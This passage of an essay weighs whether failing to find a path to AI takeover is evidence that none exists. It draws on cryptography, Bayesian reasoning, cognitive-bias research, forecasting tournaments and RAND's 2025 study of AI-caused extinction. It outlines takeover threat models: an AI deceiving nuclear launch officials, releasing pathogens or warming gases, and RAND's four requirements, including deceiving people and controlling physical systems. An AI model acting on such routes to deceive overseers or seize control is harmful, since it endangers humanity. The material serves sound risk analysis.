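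An argument can fail the condition and still carry some weight. A detection rate of 0.2 is far too low to meet it, but a failed search would still lower the probability that a path exists from 0.5 to about 0.44. Wykstra and Perrine use a careless card dealer to illustrate the difference between shifting a probability and settling a question. If you glimpse that the next card is red, the chance that it is the jack of hearts doubles from one in 52 to one in 26, but it is almost certainly still a different card.

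The philosopher Justin McBrayer objected that CORNEA would rule out a great deal of good evidence. Suppose a man holds one lottery ticket and doesn't know whether the lottery sold one ticket or a million. He learns that it sold a million and reasonably concludes that he will lose. But he would have learned the same thing even if he were about to win, so CORNEA would rule out his evidence.

Wykstra and Perrine reply that McBrayer should ask how probable the evidence is given that the man wins, rather than look at the possible world most like ours in which he wins. If the man thought it equally likely that the lottery sold one ticket or a million, then the probability that it sold a million, given that he wins, is about one in a million, so the evidence easily passes the test.

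I think their reply is right, and it matters for the no-path argument. A proponent could say that in the world most like ours that contains a path, the path is so obscure that everyone's search fails as it did here. On that reading, no failed search could ever count against anything. If we treat the question as one about probability instead, we have to consider all the ways a path might exist, including obvious ones, and weight each by how likely it is.

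None of this helps a searcher find out what d is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* reports a worry that CORNEA leads to a regress, since the belief that a search would have succeeded needs support of its own, and so does whatever supports it. In practice, people stop the regress by testing the searcher. Software engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program and count how many the testers find. If the testers catch 18 out of 20, the engineers can guess that they also catch about nine in ten of the real bugs, provided that the real bugs are no harder to find. Nobody can plant paths to takeover, so the nearest substitute would be to give people hard strategic problems with known answers. Even then, real paths to takeover might be harder to find than the answers to those problems.

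### Ciphers that their designers cannot break

Bruce Schneier (1998), in his computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, told aspiring designers that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can create a cipher that they themselves can't break. The novelist Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, although Charles Babbage had complained of much the same thing in 1864. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier writes that people make a cipher, fail to break it, and then mistakenly treat their own failure as evidence that it is unbreakable.

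In college, Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented an encryption scheme that he thought no government could break. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in breaking ciphers. He had looked for an attack and found none, but he had almost no chance of finding one. A designer who overlooks a weakness while building a cipher will probably overlook it again while checking.

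Schneier thought the only way to show a cipher's strength was to let the best cryptographers attack it for years. His own team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, their entry in a competition to choose a new American encryption standard. The competition had 15 entries, and the teams also attacked each other's designs. Schneier's group had already published attacks on two rival ciphers. The attackers in such a contest know the relevant techniques, can see the whole design, and gain a reputation by breaking it. If a weakness exists, there is a good chance one of them will find and report it. Their failure to break a cipher is therefore much stronger evidence that it is secure than the designer's own failure, even though both would say only that they couldn't break it.

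Many ciphers are unbroken only because nobody has bothered to attack them. Schneier warned that experts wouldn't give a second glance to a cipher that an unknown person had posted to a newsgroup. Such a cipher can stay unbroken for decades without anyone learning how secure it is. Ordinary use isn't a good test either. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier contrasts random faults, which trials can reveal, with an adversary who makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. For the same reason, people's years of using AI systems without losing control of the world mostly don't amount to a search for paths to takeover. They would amount to one to the extent that those systems were able to take over and were trying to.

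Someone who concludes that an AI couldn't get past humanity's defences because they can't see how it would is vouching for a security system. Schneier asks such people what systems they have broken. Most of the participants in mukashi's thread have presumably broken none, and failing to find a path in five minutes is weaker evidence than failing after years of trying. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, however, did make a serious search.

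Even a serious search for paths to takeover is less informative than attacks on ciphers, because a success is less likely to be made public. A cryptographer who breaks a famous cipher publishes at once, but someone who thinks of a good way to end the world may well keep it quiet, as the LessWrong moderators asked people to do. If a path exists, and searchers have a 0.6 chance of finding it and a 0.5 chance of reporting what they find, outsiders have only a 0.3 chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing should then lower an outsider's probability that a path exists from 0.5 to about 0.41, instead of the 0.29 that would be justified if every discovery were reported.

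Cryptographers can also check an attack by running it. Nobody can run a takeover plan, so people disagree about whether a search for one has failed. If the scenario that a commenter agreed to delete had been an attack on a cipher, mukashi and the commenter could have tested it in an afternoon.

### Counting heads

How much evidence ten failed searches provide depends on how independent the searchers are. If each has a detection rate of 0.2 and they search independently, the probability that all ten miss an existing path is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Their combined detection rate is therefore nearly 0.9, and their failure lowers a 0.5 probability that a path exists to about 0.10. If they think so alike that whatever one misses, the others miss too, their failure is no stronger evidence than one searcher's and lowers the probability only to about 0.44.

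Real groups lie somewhere in between. The members of an internet forum have read many of the same books and posts, and once somebody has suggested nanotechnology or engineered viruses, everyone else starts from there. If a burglar, a central banker and a retired general all failed to find a path, that would probably be stronger evidence that none exists than the same failure by a larger group of programmers.

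Recruiting different people doesn't always help, however, because some paths may be hard for anyone to spot. Suppose that if a path exists, there is a 0.2 chance that everyone would spot it and a 0.8 chance that nobody would. The detection rate is then 0.2 for one searcher and still 0.2 for ten thousand, however varied their backgrounds.

Something like this happened in cryptography. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of slightly different messages, and it broke several existing ciphers. The academics who had studied ciphers in public during the 1970s and 1980s didn't have this technique, so having more of them look for attacks might not have helped much. Don Coppersmith, who had helped IBM design the older American encryption standard, then revealed that IBM's team had known the technique since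 1974 and had kept it secret at the National Security Agency's request. For about sixteen years, outsiders could have mistaken the public's failure to find certain attacks for evidence that there were none.

### Paths that only a stronger planner could find

The chess reply depends on this possibility. A proponent can concede that people have searched well for the paths they are able to find, and still hold that others exist. Call a path *findable* if capable humans could find it, and *hidden* if only a stronger planner could. For simplicity, suppose that at most one of the two kinds exists.

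Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.3 to there being a findable path, 0.2 to a hidden path, and 0.5 to no path. People then search very well, with a 0.9 chance of detecting a findable path and no chance of detecting a hidden one, and find nothing.

| What is true | Before the search | Chance that the search comes back empty | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a findable path | 0.30 | 0.1 | about 0.04 |
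| There is a hidden path | 0.20 | 1 | about 0.27 |
| There is no path | 0.50 | 1 | about 0.68 |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of an empty search gives 0.03, 0.20 and 0.50. Each figure in the last column is one of these products divided by their total, 0.73. The column adds up to 0.99 because of rounding.

The search nearly rules out findable paths, which lowers the overall probability of a path from 0.5 to about 0.32. A proponent who ignores that drop is making a mistake. The probability of a hidden path rises, but so does the probability of no path, because findable paths have lost most of their share. "No path" is still two and a half times as likely as a hidden path, as it was before the search, so failing to find a path isn't evidence that one is hidden rather than absent.

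More searching of the same sort soon stops helping. Even if humans ruled out every findable path with certainty, the probability of a hidden one would be 0.2 out of the remaining 0.7, or about 0.29. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives a good example of this limit. The fact that the sun rises and sets counts against a version of heliocentrism in which the same side of the earth always faces the sun, but not against one in which the earth also spins. Once you have discarded the first version, more sunrises give you no further evidence against heliocentrism.

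The conclusion depends a good deal on how someone divides up the starting probabilities. Suppose two people both begin at 0.5 that a path exists, and both trust the search. The first thinks humans could find nearly any path there is, and puts 0.45 on findable and 0.05 on hidden. The second puts 0.2 on findable and 0.3 on hidden. After the search fails, the first is at about 0.16 and the second at about 0.39. More reports of failed searches won't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how often a stronger planner finds a path that people can't.

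No human search can count directly against hidden paths, so it's fair to find them a bit too convenient, but a specific obstacle can still rule them out. In cryptography the best example is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper who has only the scrambled message can learn nothing about the original except its length. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because every possible message of that length remains exactly as likely as it was before.

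Such a proof applies to a real system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions. In the same 1998 newsletter, Schneier reviewed a company called TriStrata, which advertised a one-time pad. He found that its product didn't use one, so the proofs didn't apply. He also found that the security of every message depended on central servers that could forge messages and rewrite their own records. To rule out hidden paths to takeover, a doubter needs something like Shannon's proof for the real world, and nobody has offered one.

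### Unconceived alternatives

The history of science is one possible source of evidence for putting the probability of a hidden path at 0.2, rather than 0.3 or 0.001. In 1914 the physicist Pierre Duhem considered an experiment meant to decide whether light is a stream of particles or a wave in some medium. He argued that even if the experiment refuted the particle theory, it wouldn't prove the wave theory, because light might be something else that nobody had thought of, as physicists now think it is.

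The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from experience in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (detailed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). As physics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to the present, the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which scientists had not yet thought of. Stanford claims that this has happened repeatedly in virtually every field, and infers that today's best theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has conceived. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, describes the argument as a combination of two older challenges, that the evidence fits more than one theory and that past theories accepted as true turned out to be false.

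Stanford criticizes reasoning by elimination, in which you reject every alternative you can think of and accept what is left. The no-path argument often works this way. Mukashi went through the available plans, rejected each one, and concluded that there probably isn't a way to do it.

Stanford infers from the historical record that there are unconceived alternatives, just as you can be confident that a long book contains misprints without being able to point to one. The natural demand for an example misses the point, since anyone who could produce one would have conceived it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher did make such a demand, writing "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious", but he was discussing rival theories that make exactly the same predictions as ours. Stanford largely agrees with him about those.

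A more serious objection is that the record may no longer apply. Michael Devitt, among others, has argued that scientists' methods and instruments have improved enormously, so failures in the seventeenth century are a poor guide to what scientists will miss now. Today's scientists may have a higher detection rate. Stanford has replied that some changes have made them worse at this task, because peer review, professional careers and dependence on large grants reward scientists for solving problems within the accepted theory and penalize them for straying far from it. I find this only half convincing. Those pressures are real, but there are vastly more scientists now than in Newton's day, and some still explore ideas far from the accepted theory.

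Devitt's objection is weak, at least for paths to takeover. The search for them is recent, few people have worked on it full time, and their methods are far less developed than those of a mature science. If Stanford's history applies to anything in the AI debate, it applies to this kind of early, patchy search.

Stanford's argument about unconceived scientific theories supports less about AI takeover than proponents might like. A scientific theory always has some alternative, at least on paper, just as infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. Most of those curves are silly, and Stanford doesn't rest his case on them, but they show that possible theories never run out. There is no guarantee, however, that even one path to takeover exists. People may fail to find one for the same reason they fail to find a working design for a perpetual motion machine, which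 is that there is none to find.

Another problem with using his record to support *hidden* paths is that it can only include alternatives people eventually thought of. Nobody in Aristotle's time had conceived of Newton's theory, for example, but Newton later did. In the terms used above, these theories were findable but took centuries to find. That is a good reason to set the detection rate for a few years of searching well below 0.9, but not to raise the 0.2 probability of a hidden path. If the detection rate were 0.3 in the example with the table, the probability of a findable path would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.23, and the overall probability of a path would be about 0.45.

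In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill came closer to the idea of hidden alternatives. He thought that besides the hypotheses we can compare there are probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive", because nothing in our experience resembles them. It is hard for us to find evidence of this ourselves. The evidence would have to come from cases in which a stronger searcher found what weaker searchers had missed in the same place. Schneier tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer new versions of his cipher, each fixed after the cryptographer had broken the last. Eventually the cryptographer showed him three envelopes, said that each contained a different attack on the latest version, and let him open one. He told the amateur to return when he had discovered the other two, and never heard from him again.

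## How ease of imagining affects probability judgments

Nobody has measured how likely it is, before any search, that a path to AI takeover exists, or how often searches would find one if it did, so people estimate both by intuition. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it or think of examples, which they called the *availability heuristic*. This works fairly well because common things usually come to mind more easily than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an event easy or hard to picture.

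Each side of the AI debate can accuse the other of misjudging the probability of takeover because of how easy or hard it is to imagine. Doubters may underestimate the probability because they have no scenario in mind, and proponents may overestimate it because they have rehearsed one so many times. Experiments support both accusations, but some have held up better than others.

### A car that fails to start

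A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". They asked people what share of starting failures belonged under each branch. Some people saw a shorter tree that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so those faults belonged under "all other problems".

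Students who saw the full tree put about 8% of cases under "all other problems". Based on those students' estimates for the branches missing from the shorter tree, students who saw the shorter tree should have put about 47% there, but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches, but adding detail to the tree made little difference.

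A doubter who considers four takeover scenarios and rejects them all is in much the same position as someone with the shorter tree. The doubter knows that a takeover could happen some other way, but probably gives that possibility too little weight. Proponents can make the same mistake about survival. The LessWrong commenter who could think of no reason for an AGI to fail except stupidity had a very short list of things that might save humanity, and probably gave too little weight to "all other".

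The comparison with cars is imperfect. Fischhoff and his colleagues knew that the branches they removed contained real faults, but nobody knows whether the "all other" branch for AI takeover contains anything.

Psychologists have also disagreed about why people neglect the missing branches. People may fail to think of the missing causes, file them under a neighbouring branch, or trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* and concluded that the main problem was availability, meaning that people failed to think of the missing causes, and that ambiguity about the categories added to it.

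In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen offered an explanation that doesn't require any failure of imagination. They suggested that people start by dividing the probability equally among the options they see, then adjust too little for what they know. Each branch would start at about 14% when there are seven and at 25% when there are four. "All other problems" would therefore start at 25% in the shorter list, although it covers four of the original seven branches, which together would start at about 57%. Fox and Clemen called this *partition dependence* and found it in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

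Partition dependence held up fairly well in a replication. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of related experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans recruited online. They found the effect in most of the scenarios, but it was weaker than in the original experiments. They called the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*.

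An estimate of AI risk can depend largely on how many options the question offers, even though the number of options provides no information about AI. Someone with no idea whether a superintelligence would take over may start near 50% when the question is yes or no, and near 10% when takeover is one of ten listed futures.

### Describing the same event in more detail

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put the fault-tree result into a general theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. Writing s for support, the judged probability of A as against B is:

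s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing a general description with a list of particular ways it could come true usually makes people judge it more probable, even though the list covers the same events. Tversky and Koehler called this replacement *unpacking*.

In one study, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students considered accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. In reality, about 92% of deaths were natural and 8% were not. Considering the causes separately therefore made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate and the estimate for unnatural deaths less accurate.

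Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person's support for "takeover" is 1 and their support for "no takeover" is 4. They will put the probability of takeover at 20%. If a proponent lists several ways takeover could happen and doubles the support for it, the estimate rises to 33%. If a doubter lists several ways it could fail to happen and doubles the support for "no takeover", the estimate falls to 11%. In either case, the person may have learned nothing new.

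The theory also implies that a common consistency test won't detect the problem. Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%. Someone who says 33% for takeover and 67% for no takeover would pass the test, and so would someone who says 11% and 89%.

However, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking can lower an estimate if the examples are untypical. People thought death from disease less likely when the description listed pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "or any other disease". So a doubter who has heard only about exotic takeover scenarios may give a lower estimate than one who has heard about none. Proponents who want doubters to account for scenarios they haven't imagined should probably begin with an ordinary one, such as an AI that earns money.

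### Picturing it happening

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the American presidential election, a few weeks before the 1976 vote. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some of them to explain the victory as well made no further difference, which suggests that imagining it was enough.

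The results of Carroll's second experiment were less clear. He asked 93 undergraduates to imagine either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. This is odd if imagining success made them more confident in the team.

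In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter got similar results for personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also had some homeowners imagine enjoying cable television, while others only heard about its benefits. About 47% of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The higher subscription rate shows that they wanted cable television more, but it doesn't show that they had changed their estimate of any probability.

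Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested what happens when people find something hard to imagine. They told students about an illness with either familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, or symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the same description, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

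This experiment is the closest to mukashi's situation, since the difficulty of imagining a path may have lowered mukashi's estimate by more than the failed search justified. But how hard it is to picture an inflamed liver has nothing to do with how contagious a disease is, while mukashi's difficulty was partly evidence about whether the plans would work. Mukashi could easily picture an AGI with hostile plans, but the plans kept ending with somebody unplugging it.

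Newer experiments have found less support for the idea that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. For *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) published their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. They divided 277 participants into four groups. One imagined sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and shooting, another imagined that this could have happened in the past, a third thought abstractly about terror attacks, and the fourth did none of these. All four groups rated the risk of future attacks about the same.

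One possible reason is that everybody can already picture a terror attack. So Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, tested floods and extreme temperatures with 170 participants, and again found no effect. They had meant to compare a hard-to-imagine hazard with an easy one, but participants found the two equally difficult to imagine, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards that are hard to imagine. Both studies also measured perceived *risk*, which combines probability and severity. People rating a risk often pay attention mainly to severity, so the studies could have missed a change in their probability judgments.

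In a pilot study for the climate experiment, Bø and Wolff also asked tourists in Bergen how easily they could imagine various effects of climate change and how likely they thought those effects were. Across 746 answers, ease of imagining and judged likelihood had a moderately strong correlation of 0.44. The correlation doesn't show whether ease of imagining affected judged likelihood, because people may find it easier to imagine what they already expect. The same uncertainty applies to a proponent who can describe an AI takeover in detail, since they may have worked out the detail because they were already worried.

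### Good stories and less probable ones

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. This is a mistake, called the *conjunction fallacy*, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. The mistake was less common in a group asked to choose which description to bet on (56%) and in a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%).

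Their forecasting experiments are more directly relevant to AI. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average answers were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

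Forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this outcome required an additional event.

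The usual lesson is that proponents should distrust their own stories. A takeover scenario in which an AI earns money, rents computers and hires people to build a laboratory seems more believable than "the AI takes over somehow", but each required step can only lower the scenario's probability. Tversky and Kahneman warned against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities. They pointed out that people judge an outcome that comes about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, to be more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

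The Istanbul result can also be used against doubters. The two groups' average estimates are inconsistent, but the result doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story was so neat. Or the others may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of anything that would make the superpowers break off relations, the same mistake made by people given the shorter fault tree. A doubter who is asked about takeover without an explanation of how it might happen is in the same position as the forecasters who didn't read about Poland. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that scenarios can help to stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A detailed path to takeover may therefore be a good answer to someone who says there is none, even if it is a bad guide to how likely takeover is.

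Researchers have long disputed how far the conjunction fallacy is really a fallacy. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this research don't violate probability theory. One reason critics give is that people may not use words like "probable" and "and" as the experimenters intended. Asking for counts rather than probabilities avoids some of this ambiguity. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people to each estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was about 10 for bank tellers and about 19 for bank tellers who were also feminists. But the effect did not appear for a man called James, the rebellious son of two artists. Participants guessed that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists, which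 is consistent with probability theory.

The fallacy is therefore real, but whether it occurs depends on the story. A takeover scenario won't inflate everyone's probability estimate just by being long, because the added detail has to make the outcome seem to follow. A detail such as a secret laboratory may instead lower some readers' estimates by making the scenario sound like a film.

### The unfamiliar and the improbable

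The economist Thomas Schelling described much the same problem before most of this research existed. In his 1962 foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the warnings before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, he complained of "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that planners haven't considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it.

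In 2004, the 9/11 Commission listed failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. It recommended that the government find a way to make imagination routine, even bureaucratic. Proponents like to quote Schelling and the commission because both seem to say that officials relied on the no-path argument, and that they or other people died as a result.

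Before the attacks on Pearl Harbor and of September 11, people had imagined something quite close to what happened. In March 1941, two American commanders in Hawaii wrote that the most likely and dangerous form of attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from aircraft carriers. Before 2001, American air defence staff had planned exercises in which terrorists used hijacked airliners as weapons, although they mostly assumed that the planes would come from abroad. In both cases, people gave the possibility too little weight or didn't act on it. Merely giving doubters a scenario wouldn't necessarily fix that kind of failure.

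Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of various outcomes, and later they tried to remember their estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, they generally remembered higher probabilities than they had given. Wohlstetter made a similar point about Pearl Harbor, where the relevant signals had arrived among a great many irrelevant ones. The 9/11 commission admitted that hindsight was a handicap in writing its report.

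Like lists of failed predictions, inquiries leave out the strange attacks that planners dismissed and that never came, because nobody investigates them. Most strange possibilities, taken individually, are presumably improbable. Schelling's remark is a good reason to reconsider a possibility that was dismissed only because it seemed strange, but it gives little support for raising its probability by any particular amount.

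### Forecasters who disagree about extinction

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants, who argued in teams, were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

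Forecasters who gave low estimates of extinction risk stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and expected humans to notice and respond. They also doubted that an AI would have a reason to try. Those who gave high estimates expected AI systems to surpass humans and pursue goals their makers hadn't intended. They also thought competition would push companies to build such systems before anyone knew how to control them. The estimates cover only extinction, so they don't show how likely the forecasters thought it was that humans would lose control but survive.

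In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The question was broader this time, covering existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

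The sceptics hardly changed their estimates after eight weeks of exposure to the other side's best arguments, far more than Carroll's students had. This is evidence against the view that sceptics only need to be given a scenario. The group was small, most of the sceptics were superforecasters who had already heard the arguments in 2022, and people who have defended a number in public may be slow to change it. But if their estimates were low mainly because the "all other" branch was unfilled, filling it should have made more of a difference.

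Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly everything by 2100. They differed more about how quickly things would go wrong after that. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%. The institute also found that the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence for such a dramatic claim, while the worried group thought that building something smarter than humans was a sharp enough break to make past experience a poor guide.

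In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. However, the institute found no relationship between how well participants did on the questions with known answers and how likely they thought extinction was. A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematical ability can correct that mistake without changing an extinction estimate that rests on how people would respond.

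The institute's 2026 surveys suggest that experts' forecasts of AI progress are still too slow. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as an AI better than a top-10% professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

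These forecasts are about capability, not the likelihood of takeover, but they make it less plausible that the old gap came from superforecasters expecting slower progress. If superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, any who still give much lower estimates of extinction must disagree with experts about what happens once AGI exists.

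## Attempts to write out a path to catastrophe

Part of that disagreement is about how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published an attempt to find out. They tested the no-path argument by searching for a path, starting from a hypothesis that a single good scenario would refute.

### RAND's search

Vermeer and his colleagues hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining whether an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or gases that would heat the planet. They did not examine whether an AI would want to kill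 everyone.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered governments giving AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the officials who make those decisions, and an AI seizing control of the weapons. But even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive and could rebuild the population. Extinction is a very demanding standard, because even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough to rebuild.

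They were less sure about pathogens. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that cut themselves off once a pandemic began, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff.

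The team had started out believing that no tool could reach everybody, but they found that heating the planet could. They wrote that this scenario "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were describing what the gases could do, whoever released them, and they added that it was unclear how an AI would contribute. An AI would still have to organize chemical manufacturing on a vast scale without anyone stopping it, and whether it could do so depends on how capable it is and how closely people are watching.

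According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means:

1. the objective of causing it
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
4. the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four, so extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, to bring about. Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody would build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

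This is useful evidence, because the researchers told readers where they had looked and named specific obstacles. But their search did produce one scenario they couldn't exclude and another that would work for somebody. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis harder to refute. A path can be real even if no one can show conclusively that it would work, so a team that requires such proof has a lower detection rate and could miss many real paths.

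Judging the three technologies separately has a similar effect, because an obstacle that would stop each one alone may not stop a combination of them. The team acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

Most of the obstacles could also disappear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cited that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That list overlaps heavily with RAND's. Companies are working to help AI plan further ahead and to give it more access, because customers will pay for both, and Axios noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously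 and maliciously. RAND's second and fourth requirements are ordinary engineering goals that companies can work toward, unlike a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of work could produce.

### Killing everyone and controlling everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that warns the public about threats to humanity, published a reply a month after the study came out. It objected that the researchers had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three technologies. They had tried to predict what something much smarter than themselves would do, which the Observatory considered a poor method.

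This is the chess reply, and it weakens any inference from RAND's three cases to all cases, but it doesn't provide a fourth case. Someone could have made the same objection if the team had examined thirty technologies, so it can't be a reason to ignore what they found about the three.

The Observatory also objected that people who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. It gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

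The Rotterdam figure leaves out most of what made the Dutch surrender. German troops had been fighting in the country for four days, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Over the following year, German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, roughly one person in 1,100, but Britain didn't surrender, largely because no German army could get there. So the share of people killed is a poor guide to whether a country will surrender. An AI would also need some equivalent of the army, such as robots, human followers or control of essential systems, and its takeover would have to outlast the five years that Germany occupied the Netherlands.

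Even so, the Observatory is right that taking control requires far less killing than causing extinction, and RAND's list of requirements helps show how much easier it might be. An AI seeking control wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction. It also wouldn't need to survive without human maintainers, because people would still be there to run the power stations. It would still need access to physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive. It would also have to keep billions of living people from taking control back, a requirement RAND had no reason to consider.

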